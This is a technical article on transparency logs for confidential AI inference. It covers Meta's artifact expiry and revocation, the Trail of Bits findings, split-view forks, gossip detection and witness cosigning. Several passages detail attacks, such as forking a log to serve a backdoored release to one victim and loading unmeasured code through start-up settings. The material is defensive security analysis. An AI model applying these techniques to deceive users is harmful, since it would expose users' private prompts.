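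The log itself is only about 3,500 lines of C++ because the researchers left compilation to other TEEs. A provider first registers a policy that specifies the build environment. The cloud company can then start a build whenever a patch arrives, but the log accepts the result only if the attestation matches that policy. The researchers tried this on several existing projects, including OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and Triton, a program that serves AI models, and had to change only a few lines of each project's container build file. The service could register 1,550 claims per second, far more than a provider with weekly releases would need.

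These checks can block a bad release before any client accepts it, whereas a Rekor entry may only help people find one later. But they also require more software to work correctly. The service runs in its own TEEs, and someone who broke into them could register claims that violate the rules or issue receipts for claims that aren't in the log. An auditor could discover this by replaying the log, unless the cloud company had blocked access to it. Members of a consortium vote on important changes to the service, which limits what the cloud company can do alone.

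Microsoft has since announced a preview of Signing Transparency, a managed service built on the same ledger technology. It checks each signature and the signer's identity against a policy before recording them, and it signs its receipts with a key that never leaves a TEE. When Microsoft logs its own cloud software there, it both signs the releases and operates the log. Outsiders then have to rely on the hardware and on audits, because the log isn't run by a separate party as it is for Google and Tinfoil.

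## When a logged release should no longer be trusted

A client that checks only whether a measurement is in the log will accept a release that is years out of date. The provider can't delete the entry without causing the log to fail its consistency checks, and investigators may need the entry as a record of what the fleet used to run. The provider therefore has to retire the release some other way, and clients have to check whether it has been retired.

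If someone finds a flaw in a release, such as a bug that lets an outsider read prompts, clients should refuse that release within hours. More often, a release needs retiring because the provider has replaced it. The old release has no known flaws, but it lacks newer security fixes, so clients can stop accepting it on a schedule.

Sometimes the code is sound but the measurement omits something, so a tampered node and an intact one report the same value. This contradicts the second premise of the claim about the fleet, that the measurements cover all code that matters. A client that rejects that measurement also rejects the intact nodes, and investigators can't tell from the log which kind of node handled a request.

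WhatsApp's Private Processing is a useful case because Meta has documented how it retires software and let outside reviewers publish the gaps they found.

### Separate records for separate parts

Meta divides a node's software into parts that it can update independently. The protected virtual machine starts from a base image containing the operating system, then loads a container with the application, along with models, prompts and other data. Meta calls each part an artifact and logs each type of artifact under its own label, or namespace. The October 2026 edition of Meta's guide lists twelve namespaces. The orchestrator, the program that receives requests from phones, has separate namespaces for its base image, its container and its prompts. The predictor, which runs the language model, has four namespaces. The others include one for the certificates of host machines and one for the list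 of withdrawn artifacts.

To release an artifact, Meta archives a copy and sends its digest to Cloudflare, which numbers, timestamps and signs it. The phone checks these signatures against a Cloudflare public key built into WhatsApp.

Checking the namespace matters as much as checking the signature. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, the full report of the Trail of Bits review, that clients ignored the namespace. Cloudflare also kept test logs for Meta, and these logs had few access controls and no monitoring. An insider could have added a malicious image to a test log, and phones would have accepted it.

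Meta responded by shipping WhatsApp with a list of trusted namespaces. The reviewers pointed out that a client could still connect to the wrong type of trusted node. The October 2026 guide describes a tighter rule, under which phones accept a machine image only from the namespace of the service they are meant to contact.

### Expiry for superseded releases

Each type of artifact has a lifetime, which runs from the timestamp in Cloudflare's signature. Meta issues a new base image every week to pick up kernel updates, and each image expires after a few weeks (three in 2025, according to Hess and colleagues). Models change less regularly, so they stay valid for months.

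With weekly releases and a three-week limit, a client accepts about three base images at any time, even if the log holds ten years' worth. An attacker who finds a hole in an old image can use it only until the signature expires, even if Meta never learns of it. The limit also means Meta has to restart its nodes on newer images before the old signatures expire, because a container or base image can't change while the virtual machine is running.

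A phone needs only a clock to enforce expiry. Enforcement is harder when nodes check one another, because a dishonest host could set a virtual machine's clock back and make an expired image look current. Meta uses a counter in AMD's processor that the hypervisor can't influence, and sets it at boot from an authenticated time server. The phone also sends its own time with each request, and the orchestrator uses the later of the phone's time and its own when it checks other nodes. A slow phone clock therefore can't weaken the check, though a fast one may cause the phone's own request to be refused.

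When the review began, clients didn't check the age of a signature, so an insider could have brought back an old image with a published vulnerability and directed traffic to it. Hess and colleagues suggested building a minimum version number into WhatsApp and, in the longer term, making signatures expire after 24 hours, with Meta resubmitting every current artifact each day.

Meta chose to let signatures last longer than a day and to keep a separate list of withdrawn artifacts. With daily signatures, it could have retired a release simply by not resubmitting it. But daily resubmission would have added at least one log entry per artifact per day, and the service would have stopped whenever resubmission failed for a day.

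### Revocation for flawed releases

Three weeks is too long to keep accepting a release with a known vulnerability, so Meta maintains one revocation list for all its artifacts. Cloudflare signs each version of the list, and the node includes the current one in the evidence it sends. The client refuses to connect if the list is missing, if its signature has expired or if it includes anything the node has loaded.

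The client receives the whole list, so it can check that a release isn't on it without the log-backed map that would otherwise prove absence efficiently. The list can stay short because it only has to include artifacts that haven't yet expired.

Meta publishes a new list every three hours, and each signature is valid for 24 hours. The virtual machine receives the list from its host through a channel that stays open while the machine runs. Software inside the machine uses the newest list it has, but a hostile host can withhold newer ones.

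Suppose Meta publishes a list at noon on Monday and decides at 1 p.m. to revoke a flawed image:

1. At 3 p.m. Meta publishes a list that names the image. Honest nodes pick it up, and clients begin to refuse any of them that still run the image.
2. A hostile host keeps the 3 p.m. list from its node, which goes on presenting the noon list. Clients accept it because Cloudflare's signature is still valid.
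3. At noon on Tuesday the signature on the old list expires. From then on the host must either deliver a newer list, which names the image, or have every client refuse the node.

The node stayed usable for 23 hours after the decision and 21 hours after the new list came out. In general, if Meta publishes a list every *p* hours and each signature lasts *v* hours, the last list without the revocation remains usable for between *v* − *p* and *v* hours after the decision. With Meta's figures, that is 21 to 24 hours. The reviewers' daily signatures would have achieved about the same.

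A shorter lifetime would reduce the delay but make outages more likely. If signatures lasted six hours, a hostile node could exploit a delay of three to six hours, but two missed lists in a row would take the whole service down. The service can currently miss seven in a row without going down.

The delay for users could be longer. The client checks the list when it connects, so a session that opens just before the old list expires may continue past that point. Somebody also has to find the flaw and report it before Meta can decide anything. Meta's guide says elsewhere that lists are "refreshed daily", so even an honest node could present a list that is nearly a day old if it fetches the list only once a day.

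The mechanism works best against an intruder or a rogue employee who controls some of the hosts. It protects much less against Meta itself, because Meta alone decides what goes on the list and could leave a flawed release off it. That release would still expire, unless Meta can get a second signature on the same digest and restart the expiry period. Meta says that Cloudflare ensures submissions are unique, which may prevent this.

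Meta handles AMD's firmware differently because it doesn't publish the firmware as an artifact. Raising the minimum firmware version requires an app update, and users who don't update keep the old minimum. The phone sends its minimum with each request, and the orchestrator holds the nodes it contacts to the stricter of that minimum and its own, so an up-to-date phone can raise the minimum for machines it never checks directly. If a serious hardware flaw has no fix, Meta says it will consider switching Private Processing off.

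### Relying on Cloudflare's word

All these checks depend on Cloudflare's signature, because the log has no Merkle tree. The threat table in Meta's guide mentions an inclusion proof, but the glossary defines a transparency proof as evidence that the log provider signed a digest. The phone can confirm that Cloudflare signed a release, but the user has to trust that Cloudflare also logged it and hasn't altered or removed the entry since.

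The signed timestamps used for web certificates involve a similar promise, but certificate logs use Merkle trees, so others can check later whether the log's operator kept it.

The entries in Cloudflare's log are numbered consecutively, which would expose a crude deletion, but their digests aren't linked to one another. Hess and colleagues describe how Cloudflare could give one researcher a digest for an entry and give a later researcher a different one. The two would discover this only by comparing their copies entry by entry, and the revocation lists alone add 2,920 entries a year.

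The reviewers proposed a small change that would make the comparison much easier. Each new entry would include a digest of the history before it:

*D*ₓ₊₁ = SHA-256( *D*ₓ, *T*ₓ₊₁ )

where *T*ₓ₊₁ is the newly logged artifact and *D*ₓ is the log's running digest after entry *x*. Two researchers with the same latest digest would then know that their entire histories matched. For the longer term, the reviewers recommended a Merkle tree and suggested looking at Sigstore's Rekor.

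Meta replied that an attacker would need the cooperation of two separate companies. Collusion between Meta and Cloudflare was outside the scope of the review, so the reviewers rated this finding informational, their lowest level. Meta also said future versions would let people verify the log cryptographically, but its guide still described the simple log 14 months later.

Users can collect some evidence themselves. WhatsApp lets them export a report that includes Cloudflare's signature, the namespace, the time and the entry number. If the public log has a different digest under that number, the user can publish the report as signed evidence of the contradiction.

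Researchers have better tools for Private Cloud Compute. Apple's research software can list the releases, check that the log is consistent and download each release's binaries. It can also boot a release in a virtual machine on an ordinary Mac, so a researcher who learns of a new type of flaw can test whether earlier releases had it. But these tools don't make a phone refuse an old release. That requires a separate rule based on the release's age or whether it has been withdrawn.

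### The Trail of Bits review

Six consultants carried out the review in February 2025. They spent two engineer-weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code. They had the source code and access to running machines, and their main assumption was that the attackers were Meta employees with physical access. They spent another five engineer-days in April and May checking Meta's fixes. They did not attempt physical attacks, and they did not review Cloudflare's software or the firmware from AMD and NVIDIA.

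Each of the eight high-severity findings undermined one of the premises behind the claim about the fleet.

| High-severity finding | Premise affected | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes loaded start-up settings after the measurement | 2: complete measurements | Nodes accept only a fixed set of settings, with restricted values |
| The measurement left out tables describing the hardware | 2: complete measurements | The measurement now covers the expected tables |
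| Nodes didn't check evidence from the graphics processor | 2: complete measurements | Nodes check it before the service starts |
| Clients believed the patch level that the firmware reported | 1: truthful hardware | Clients check AMD's certificate |
| Clients ignored namespaces | 3: clients check the log | Clients accept only trusted namespaces |
| Outsiders couldn't rebuild the machine image | 5: competent inspection | Partial: better build records, but no full reproducibility |
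| Attestations had no nonce, so an attacker could reuse one | 6: a machine the provider guards | Each attestation covers a value from the client |
| Any genuine AMD chip would pass | 6: a machine the provider guards | Partial: Meta logs the certificates of its hosts |

The table omits premise 4, that all clients see the same log, only because the reviewers had excluded collusion between Meta and Cloudflare.

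Meta resolved 16 of the 28 issues, partly resolved four, and left open eight of low or informational severity. Trail of Bits wrote in its 2026 summary that Meta had patched the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. This slightly overstates the fixes, since the full report lists two high-severity issues as only partly resolved.

The difficulty of rebuilding the image limits what the log can achieve. Under the review's security model, a malicious release is tolerable if somebody is likely to discover it eventually. The reviewers judged that a single Meta engineer could originally have hidden malicious code so well that even Meta's security staff would probably never have found it. One reason was that an important part of the image, the firmware that starts the virtual machine, was built manually, and an engineer could replace that build without a second person's review.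 Meta now builds its binaries from recorded source code or checks them against recorded digests. This gives Meta much better control over its staff, but outsiders still can't confirm that an image matches its source.

### Inputs outside the measurement

Even a complete set of valid checks can miss an attack made through the start-up settings. After the processor measured the virtual machine's initial contents, the machine read a settings file supplied by its host. Certain settings can make a program load additional code, so a malicious insider could have run unlisted code on a node whose attestation matched the log.

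The hardware tables caused a similar problem at an earlier stage. A hypervisor gives each virtual machine tables that describe its devices. These tables can contain small programs, which the operating system runs with access to memory. AMD's measurement didn't include the tables, so a hostile hypervisor could have supplied its own.

Meta fixed the two problems differently, and only one of the fixes makes changes visible in the log. It put the expected digest of the tables into the measured software, and a new boot program checks the actual tables against it. Any change to the expected tables now changes the measurement and needs a new log entry. Meta left the values of the settings unmeasured but restricted them. A node accepts only certain named settings, and each value can have at most 50 characters, which must be letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes. This blocks the known attack,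 but the values still don't appear in the log, so inspectors face the same difficulty as with the adjustable settings on Apple's nodes.

Trail of Bits' general rule is that a node must either measure an input or treat it as hostile. A node must also act on the result of its checks. In one test, Hess and colleagues altered an artifact so that it no longer matched its logged digest. The verification program reported the mismatch as an error, but the main service started anyway. Tests with valid files would not have revealed this. Meta corrected the start-up order, and the service no longer starts if verification fails.

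A digest can also miss changes to an artifact if it doesn't cover file names. For models, prompts and other artifacts that Meta keeps private, the digest covered only the contents of the files. Someone could rename files within an artifact without changing the digest, as long as the files stayed in the same alphabetical order. The software might then use a file in a way that no reviewer had considered. The reviewers rated the issue's severity low, and Meta left it open on the grounds that private artifacts can't contain code that a node would run.

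A provider that releases a fix for a gap in the measurement also has to retire every earlier release with the same gap, because those releases remain in the log and an attacker can choose whichever one is most useful. Under a three-week limit, Meta would have to revoke about three base images or wait for them to expire. A provider whose clients accept any logged release would have to find and block every affected version since the service began.

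Meta has since moved more of the measuring into software. At the time of the review, it was planning to put the application in a container separate from the base image, and the October 2026 guide describes this design in use. Inspectors no longer have to re-examine the operating system when the application changes. But the processor itself measures only the base system. Software inside the virtual machine measures the container later and adds the result to the evidence.

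Hess and colleagues, commenting on the plan, warned that a malicious or compromised application that broke out of its container could make the virtual machine report a false measurement for the container. Clients might then accept an application that Meta had never logged. Meta isolates the container with several Linux kernel features and loads it only once, at boot. A flaw in that isolation could now defeat the log check as well as expose the messages on the node.

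## Split views and how gossip detects them

Every check so far compares a node with the log that the client received. The claim about the fleet also rests on a fourth premise, that everyone receives the same log, which neither an attestation nor a Merkle proof can establish. An operator violates this premise by presenting a split view, in which different readers get conflicting logs. *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) points out that a dishonest operator could even keep a separate log for each client and follow the rules in each one.

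### Two logs with the same first hundred entries

Suppose a provider runs its own log, which has 100 entries numbered 0 to 99. The provider builds a backdoored release, X, to use against one person, and starts keeping two versions of the log. After entry 99, the public version continues with two honest releases, A and B, while the victim's version continues with X, then A and B.

```
                     100: A     101: B                   public log
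entries 0 to 99  <
                     100: X     101: A     102: B        victim's log
```

The victim's phone last checked the log when it had 100 entries. The phone now connects to a node that runs X and receives a signed checkpoint for 101 entries. A tree of that size splits into blocks of 64, 32, 4 and 1, so the inclusion proof for X consists of three digests, one for each of the larger blocks, all of which belong to the shared history. The same three digests would also prove that the public log contains A.

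The phone hashes X's leaf together with the three digests, and the result matches the root in its checkpoint. The consistency proof from 100 entries to 101 contains the same three digests and X's leaf. The phone combines the three digests and gets the root it had stored, then adds the leaf and gets the new root. The node's attestation matches X, so the phone sends its prompt.

Meanwhile, a monitor fetches the public checkpoint for 101 entries. It runs the same checks with A's leaf instead of X's, and they also pass. Even if it downloads all 101 entries and recomputes the root, it finds nothing wrong. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz and Künnemann, 2026) explains that an append-only check compares a reader's current view only with that reader's own earlier views.

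### Keeping up the fork

After the attack, the provider wants to move the victim back to the public log, but the victim's phone has stored the root of a tree in which entry 100 is X. To switch the phone to a public log of 110 entries, the provider would have to prove that the first 101 entries produce the stored root. They don't, so no choice of digests can make the proof work.

The provider therefore has to maintain the victim's log for as long as the phone stores a checkpoint from it. It also has to add every later release to that log, or the phone will reject honest nodes. Each checkpoint the phone receives from then on conflicts with the public log, so somebody could still find evidence of a one-afternoon attack years later.

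In practice the provider may get a chance to stop maintaining the fork. A replacement phone or one that has been reset starts without a checkpoint. A client that never stores checkpoints lets the provider use a false log for a single connection and then drop it. Operators also replace logs, as Sigstore plans to do periodically with Rekor. When clients move to a new log, the provider can abandon the fork in the old one, and evidence of the fork survives only if the phone keeps its last checkpoint from the old log.

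### Old but genuine histories

In a rollback, a reader gets an earlier version of the public log. For example, after the log has grown to 110 entries, the provider might give a new phone the checkpoint it signed at 105. A valid consistency proof connects the two checkpoints, so comparing them won't reveal misconduct.

An old view of the log can't contain a release that the provider never logged publicly, but it can omit a recent entry. If clients learn from the log that a release has been withdrawn, a phone with an old view may keep accepting that release. The provider could also use a rollback against the monitors. It could log X openly, give phones the current log, and keep monitors on the checkpoint just before X for a month. The two groups would then have different views without a fork or contradictory signatures.

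The defence is to limit how old the log's newest entry can be. In the key transparency protocol that McMillion and Linker describe, the log operator declares how far that entry's timestamp may be behind or ahead of the present, and users check the timestamp against their own clocks. A log with one release a week would need either a limit longer than a week or regular dated entries between releases. The three-line checkpoint format described earlier doesn't include a date, so a service that uses it has to get the date from somewhere else.

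A stale response isn't always the operator's fault. Treitz and Künnemann note that someone on the network could replay an old response from an honest log, which would make a recent entry appear to be missing. Clients therefore need an authenticated connection to the log before they can blame its operator.

### What two readers can prove

Gossip is the exchange of checkpoints among readers to detect conflicting ones. If the victim's phone and the monitor each hold a signed checkpoint for 101 entries, the two checkpoints have different roots, and together they prove the fork to anyone who has the log's public key.

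Checkpoints for different log sizes are harder to compare, because their roots would differ even in an honest log. Suppose the phone has a checkpoint for 105 entries and the monitor has one for 110, from conflicting versions of the log. If the phone asks the operator for a consistency proof between them, the operator can only send an invalid proof or nothing. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues, 2015) treats this outcome only as a warning for others to investigate. Consistency proofs aren't signed, so anyone could have made the invalid one, and silence may just mean a network fault.

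For a log of AI releases, monitors can do better, because they can easily keep every entry. A monitor with all 110 public entries can calculate the root of the first 105 and build the consistency proof from there to the signed checkpoint for 110, without the operator's cooperation. If the phone holds a signed checkpoint for 105 entries with a different root, the two checkpoints and the monitor's proof are as conclusive as two roots for the same size. If the victim's log is longer than the public one, the monitor only has to wait for the public log to catch up.

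This evidence proves that the log's operator was dishonest, but it doesn't identify the hidden release or its author. Treitz and Künnemann modelled web certificates with Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on protocols and proves their absence. They found that sharing checkpoints lets an honest monitor blame a dishonest log, but the monitor can't tell which certificate the log hid or whether that certificate was false. This limitation matters little when a provider runs its own log, but if the fork were in Rekor, investigators would still have to find out who had made X.

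The phone could also share the entry and its inclusion proof, which would add only a few hundred bytes. The monitor would then have the measurement of the hidden release, but still not the code.

### The odds of catching a fork

Call a reader honest if they have the public log, compare checkpoints and report any conflict. Suppose each of the victim's contacts reaches an honest reader with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* contacts exposes the fork is

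1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Treitz and Künnemann use the same formula for random audits of web certificates. If each of the victim's 60 contacts has a 5% chance of revealing the fork (*n* = 60, *p* = 0.05), the chance that they all miss it is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.046, so the victim detects the fork about 95% of the time.

| Chance that one contact reaches an honest reader | After 10 contacts | After 60 contacts | After 300 contacts |
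|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 6% | 26% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row describes a victim whose every channel is under the attacker's control. The attacker can keep that victim's phone from ever receiving a conflicting checkpoint, however many it exchanges. The 60 contacts in the calculation also have to be independent, which they aren't if they all pass through one network that the attacker filters. If the attacker controls every channel of one victim in ten, and the rest have the odds in the first row, the average chance of detection after 60 contacts is about 86%, and more contacts can't raise it above 90%.

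The provider has to maintain the fork after the attack ends, so later contacts can still expose it. A phone that makes one contact a week takes almost 14 months to reach 60, at which point the provider faces the same 95% risk of detection whether it read one conversation or a thousand. Attacking more people speeds up detection. Twenty victims who make three contacts each give the same odds of detection as one victim who makes 60, even if the provider builds each victim a different false log.

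### Gossip designs for the web

The design by Chuat and colleagues uses websites as go-betweens. A browser adds its newest checkpoint to an ordinary encrypted request, and the website replies with the newest one it has received from anyone. This lets visitors who never contact each other compare views of the log. Because the checkpoints are encrypted along with the rest of the traffic, an eavesdropper can't identify the users who don't gossip in order to attack only them.

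When the two checkpoints differ in size, each side has to ask the log for a consistency proof. In a second version of the protocol, browsers and websites send the proof along with two checkpoints, which makes most of these requests unnecessary. The researchers simulated a year of web traffic in 112 countries, with 0.1% of internet users taking part. The first version added about one connection to the log for every 12 encrypted connections to websites, while the second added about one for every 17,000.

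By the end of a typical two-hour update period in the second version, 70% of participants had a checkpoint from the past day, and 64% still did when google.com was the only website taking part. The researchers acknowledge that how quickly recent checkpoints spread is only an indirect measure of how well the protocol catches attacks. They also considered a government that shows its whole population a false log. Even a national firewall would probably not hide the fork, because one traveller whose device contacted a participating website abroad would expose it.

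In the same year, *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2015) proposed three mechanisms to the IETF, the body that sets internet standards. In the first, a browser returns the signed timestamp from a web certificate to the site that sent it, and the site passes the timestamp on to auditors. In the second, which resembles the design by Chuat and colleagues, websites hold pools of checkpoints that visitors add to and collect from. In the third, the browser reports directly to an auditor that its user trusts.

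The first mechanism had a privacy problem. An IETF area director's review of a later draft describes a user who receives a timestamp from a site in one place and returns it from another, which lets the site link the two locations. The IETF working group published the last version of the proposal, by Nordberg and colleagues, in January 2018. That draft expired, and the IETF now lists the proposal as no longer active.

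In 2020, Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues quoted another researcher's verdict that gossip had "next to no deployment in the wild". They thought this was probably because the proposals needed changes to the internet's infrastructure, communication among many different parties, or a blockchain. In their own protocol, a small group of witnesses does the comparison, and each witness signs a checkpoint only if it extends the last one it saw. Clients then collect signatures from the witnesses instead of contacting other clients.

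### What browsers check today

Browsers still don't exchange checkpoints. Treitz and Künnemann examined Chrome, Edge, Firefox, Safari and Brave, and found that none requests inclusion proofs from logs. Browsers rely instead on signed promises from at least two logs to include the certificate. An attacker who wants to hide a false certificate therefore needs two log operators to cooperate, but a provider that runs the only log of its own releases can hide a false release without help.

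Chrome checks after the fact whether logs kept some of their promises. Stark and Thompson (2020) explained in *Opt-in SCT Auditing* that the browser had been verifying the signature on each promise without checking whether the log kept it. Chrome then began sending Google a sample of the promises seen by users who had chosen its enhanced protection against dangerous sites, according to DeBlasio (2021) in *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*. By 2023, according to DeBlasio's *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?*, Chrome also checked a small share of connections for users with the default protection, but none for users who had turned the protection off.

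These audits can expose a fork because Google looks for the certificate in its own view of the log, where an entry shown only to a victim will be missing. Google also receives the certificate itself, so it can identify the issuer, which checkpoints alone don't reveal. But all users depend on the same auditor, and nobody outside Google can tell if it ignores a report.

Lehmkuhl (2024), in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*, noticed that Chrome's design document gave the audit sampling rate as one in 1,000, while the source code gave one in 10,000. If 1,000 users each receive a false certificate and have one chance of an audit, the probability of detection is 63% at the first rate and under 10% at the second. Repeat visits by the same user may not help because, by Lehmkuhl's reading of the code, when Chrome doesn't select a timestamp the first time, it saves that decision.

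### Objections from the web, applied to AI services

Privacy is the main reason browsers don't check inclusion themselves. *SoK* (Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues, 2022) explains that a browser which asked a log about every certificate would reveal its user's browsing history to the log's operator. Chrome's default audits reduce the problem by making each query match several entries, so Google can't tell which one the user saw. Reporting a missing certificate is just as sensitive as asking about it, and *SoK* found that many proposals had no private way to report one.

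The objection is much weaker for an AI service. Asking the log about release 42 shows only that someone uses the service, as thousands of others do, and the client doesn't have to ask at all if the node supplies the proof. Checkpoints reveal slightly more. Trillian's guide warns that if the operator signs a new checkpoint for every entry, a user who shares one is probably interested in that entry. With weekly releases, sharing a checkpoint would disclose roughly when a phone last updated its view of the log.

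A provider could use checkpoints to track a phone by giving that phone its own fork of the log, since no other phone would then have the same root. But each checkpoint from that fork would be a signed statement that contradicts the public log, so the phone would hold evidence against the provider.

Deployment should be easier as well. Web gossip needed browser makers, website owners and auditors to adopt it together, but an AI provider can add it to its own client in one update. The provider may have a conflict of interest, because it may also be the party that gossip would catch. Developers of independent clients don't have this conflict. For a log that gains one entry a week, even a manual method could work. Researchers could publish the root they see each week, and a client could display its own root for comparison.

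The objection that gossip comes too late is stronger. *Preventing transparency log key misuse with confidential computing* (Sachde, 2024) cites a web certificate log run by WoSign whose misbehaviour came to light a year after it issued the timestamp in question. Chuat and colleagues considered speed less important than near-certain eventual detection. That is reasonable for deterring operators or removing dishonest ones, but it doesn't help a user whose prompts the provider has already read. To prevent the attack, clients would have to refuse a checkpoint until other parties had vouched for it, as the witnesses in the 2020 protocol do.

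Deterrence also depends on what happens to an operator caught presenting conflicting views. Apple forbids this for the certificate logs its devices trust, and can retire a log at any time. Websites can then get timestamps from other logs. But when an AI provider runs the only log of its releases, clients that stop trusting the log have to stop using the service.

### Anonymous routing as a defence

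A provider that can't identify the person behind a request can't easily show a false log to that person alone. Target diffusion, which keeps Apple's load balancers from learning who sent a request, might therefore also protect against split views if phones fetch their log data anonymously too.

This defence is stronger than it first appears because the provider has to keep showing the false log to any phone that has seen it. Suppose the provider can't distinguish one phone from another, so it gives the false log to one request in 1,000 at random. A phone that receives it stores the false checkpoint. The next time the phone updates its view, it has a 99.9% chance of getting the public log, in which case the consistency check fails and the phone detects the fork without contacting anyone else. For this to work, the phone has to keep its checkpoints and report the failure instead of silently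 retrying.

The defence fails if the provider can recognise the phone in some other way. In McMillion and Linker's protocol, each query includes the size of the last tree the user saw. A provider could add thousands of meaningless entries to the false log, so that no other phone would report the same size. A client can avoid this by downloading the whole log each time, which is practical when the log has only a few hundred entries.

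The provider may also be able to present a split view without knowing who anyone is. Treitz and Künnemann observe that an operator can often tell clients from monitors by their behaviour, since clients ask for single proofs and monitors download everything. It could then give every client the false log and every monitor the public one. Anonymity would not prevent this, and the clients' own consistency checks would pass. Treitz and Künnemann suggest that monitors imitate clients to make the two groups harder to tell apart. Gossip would also work well here, because a single comparison between any client and any monitor would expose the fork.

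In Apple's design, anonymity also depends on phones seeing the same log, because a phone with a false log could receive a unique key that links its anonymous requests. The provider can start this attack if it can identify the phone's owner just once. For example, it could send the false log when the phone proves its right to use the service, if log data travels over the same connection. Anonymous routing therefore can't replace comparing views of the log.

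### What Apple documents

Apple describes a gossip scheme for iMessage, which logs the encryption keys of users' devices. The Messages app puts digests from the log into a small percentage of messages, and the receiving device checks whether they are consistent with its own view of the log. The digests are inside the encrypted part of the message, so Apple's servers can't see which messages contain them, and a compromised server couldn't remove them without blocking whole conversations.

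Gossip through Apple's messaging app avoids the deployment problem that held back gossip on the web, because Apple controls the app at both ends and people already send the messages. It works less well for someone who messages few people, or only people who see the same false log. Apple also acknowledges that only outside auditors can detect some inconsistencies.

Apple's research tools let outsiders check the consistency of the Private Cloud Compute log, but only in the view they receive. Users would benefit more if researchers published their checkpoints and phones compared them with the ones they receive. Apple names the iMessage log as a model for the Private Cloud Compute log, but it is comparing their append-only records, so this isn't evidence that phones exchange Private Cloud Compute checkpoints in their messages.

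## Preventing split views with witnesses and attested ledgers

Gossip usually exposes a fork only after the victim's phone has sent its data. One way to prevent the attack is to have independent witnesses check and sign each checkpoint, and have clients reject any checkpoint without enough of their signatures. The other is to run the log itself inside a TEE, with software that maintains only one history.

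### How a witness signs a checkpoint

C2SP's *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* comes from the specification project that also defined the three-line checkpoint. Under this protocol a witness stores very little: the public keys of the logs it serves and the latest checkpoint it has signed for each. Suppose a witness last signed when a provider's log had 100 entries, and the provider now adds release A:

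1. The log operator signs a checkpoint for 101 entries.
2. The operator sends the witness this checkpoint, the size of the previous one (100) and a consistency proof between the two.
3. The witness verifies the log's signature. It refuses if the signature is invalid or if it doesn't serve that log.
4. The witness compares the old size in the request with its own record. If they differ, it refuses and returns the size it has on record, so an honest operator that has lost track can try again with the right proof.
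5. The witness verifies the consistency proof, starting from the root it stored. If the log hasn't grown, the two roots must be identical.
6. The witness saves the new checkpoint and only then returns its signature, which includes the current time.

In the earlier example of a fork, the public log continued with A while the victim's log continued with a backdoored release, X. An honest witness that has signed the public checkpoint for 101 entries will refuse the victim's, because it has the same size but a different root. The witness will also refuse every longer version of the victim's log, since no consistency proof can connect it to the stored root. If the operator sends the victim's version first, the witness will sign it and refuse the public version. The witness may also keep the refused request as possible evidence, since it contains a checkpoint with the log's valid signature.

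The witness has to compare the sizes and save the result as a single operation. Otherwise, two requests could arrive together, one for 105 entries and one for 110, and both could pass the check. If the witness then saved 110 first and 105 second, it would have no record of the last five entries and could later sign a version of the log with five different entries in their place.

C2SP's *Transparency Log Cosignatures* defines a witness's signature on a checkpoint as a statement that, at the given time, this was the largest consistent tree the witness had seen for that log. A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, an open-source log system designed around witnesses, points out that one signature rules out only a split view "presented to the witness", and that a witness's first signature for a log provides almost no assurance because the witness has no earlier checkpoint to compare with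 the new one. The contributor concludes that users need signatures from several independent witnesses.

Witnesses also don't read the entries, so one witness can serve many unrelated logs. *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* from transparency.dev gives the example of a firmware log, where a witness couldn't tell whether the logged firmware was legitimate.

The client never contacts the witnesses. The log operator collects their signatures and attaches them to the checkpoint, and the client verifies them offline along with the inclusion proof. A new phone with no stored checkpoint therefore gets the same protection as an old one. In the older signature format, each signature and its timestamp take 72 bytes. The quantum-resistant format that C2SP recommends for new deployments takes 2,428 bytes, so five signatures come to about 12 kilobytes, which is much larger than the inclusion proof but still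 a small download.

### Requiring k of n signatures

Suppose the client has the public keys of *n* witnesses and accepts a checkpoint only with valid signatures from at least *k* of them. For a fork to succeed, two conflicting checkpoints must each have *k* signatures. Let *S* be the set of witnesses that signed the first and *T* the set that signed the second. Together they can't include more than *n* witnesses, so

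|*S*| + |*T*| − |*S* ∩ *T*| ≤ *n*

Both sets have at least *k* members, which gives

|*S* ∩ *T*| ≥ 2*k* − *n*

At least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must therefore have signed both checkpoints. An honest witness never signs both, so each of them must be dishonest or have lost control of its key. This holds even if the checkpoints have different sizes or come from different months, because all the checkpoints an honest witness signs for a log belong to one growing history.

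The drawback of a higher *k* is that more witnesses have to be online. The provider can publish a checkpoint only if at least *k* of the *n* witnesses are available.

| Rule | Witnesses that must sign both sides of a fork | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 2 |

Under a 3-of-5 rule, an operator needs only one dishonest witness to create a split view. The operator sends the public checkpoint to witnesses 1 and 2 and the victim's checkpoint to witnesses 3 and 4, and witness 5 signs both. Each checkpoint then has three signatures, even though all four honest witnesses followed the protocol.

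Under a 4-of-5 rule, an operator needs at least three dishonest witnesses to create a split view. Those three can sign both versions of the log, and each of the two honest witnesses can be shown a different version, so both versions get four signatures. With only two dishonest witnesses, the operator has three honest ones to divide, so if one version gets four signatures, the other gets only three. The rule also prevents the provider from releasing an urgent patch when two witnesses are offline.

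To withstand *f* dishonest witnesses while *c* are offline, a client needs *n* ≥ 2*c* + *f* + 1 witnesses and must require signatures from *k* = *n* − *c* of them. For one dishonest witness and two offline, that means four signatures out of six. A dishonest witness can also refuse to sign, so *c* should be at least as large as *f*.

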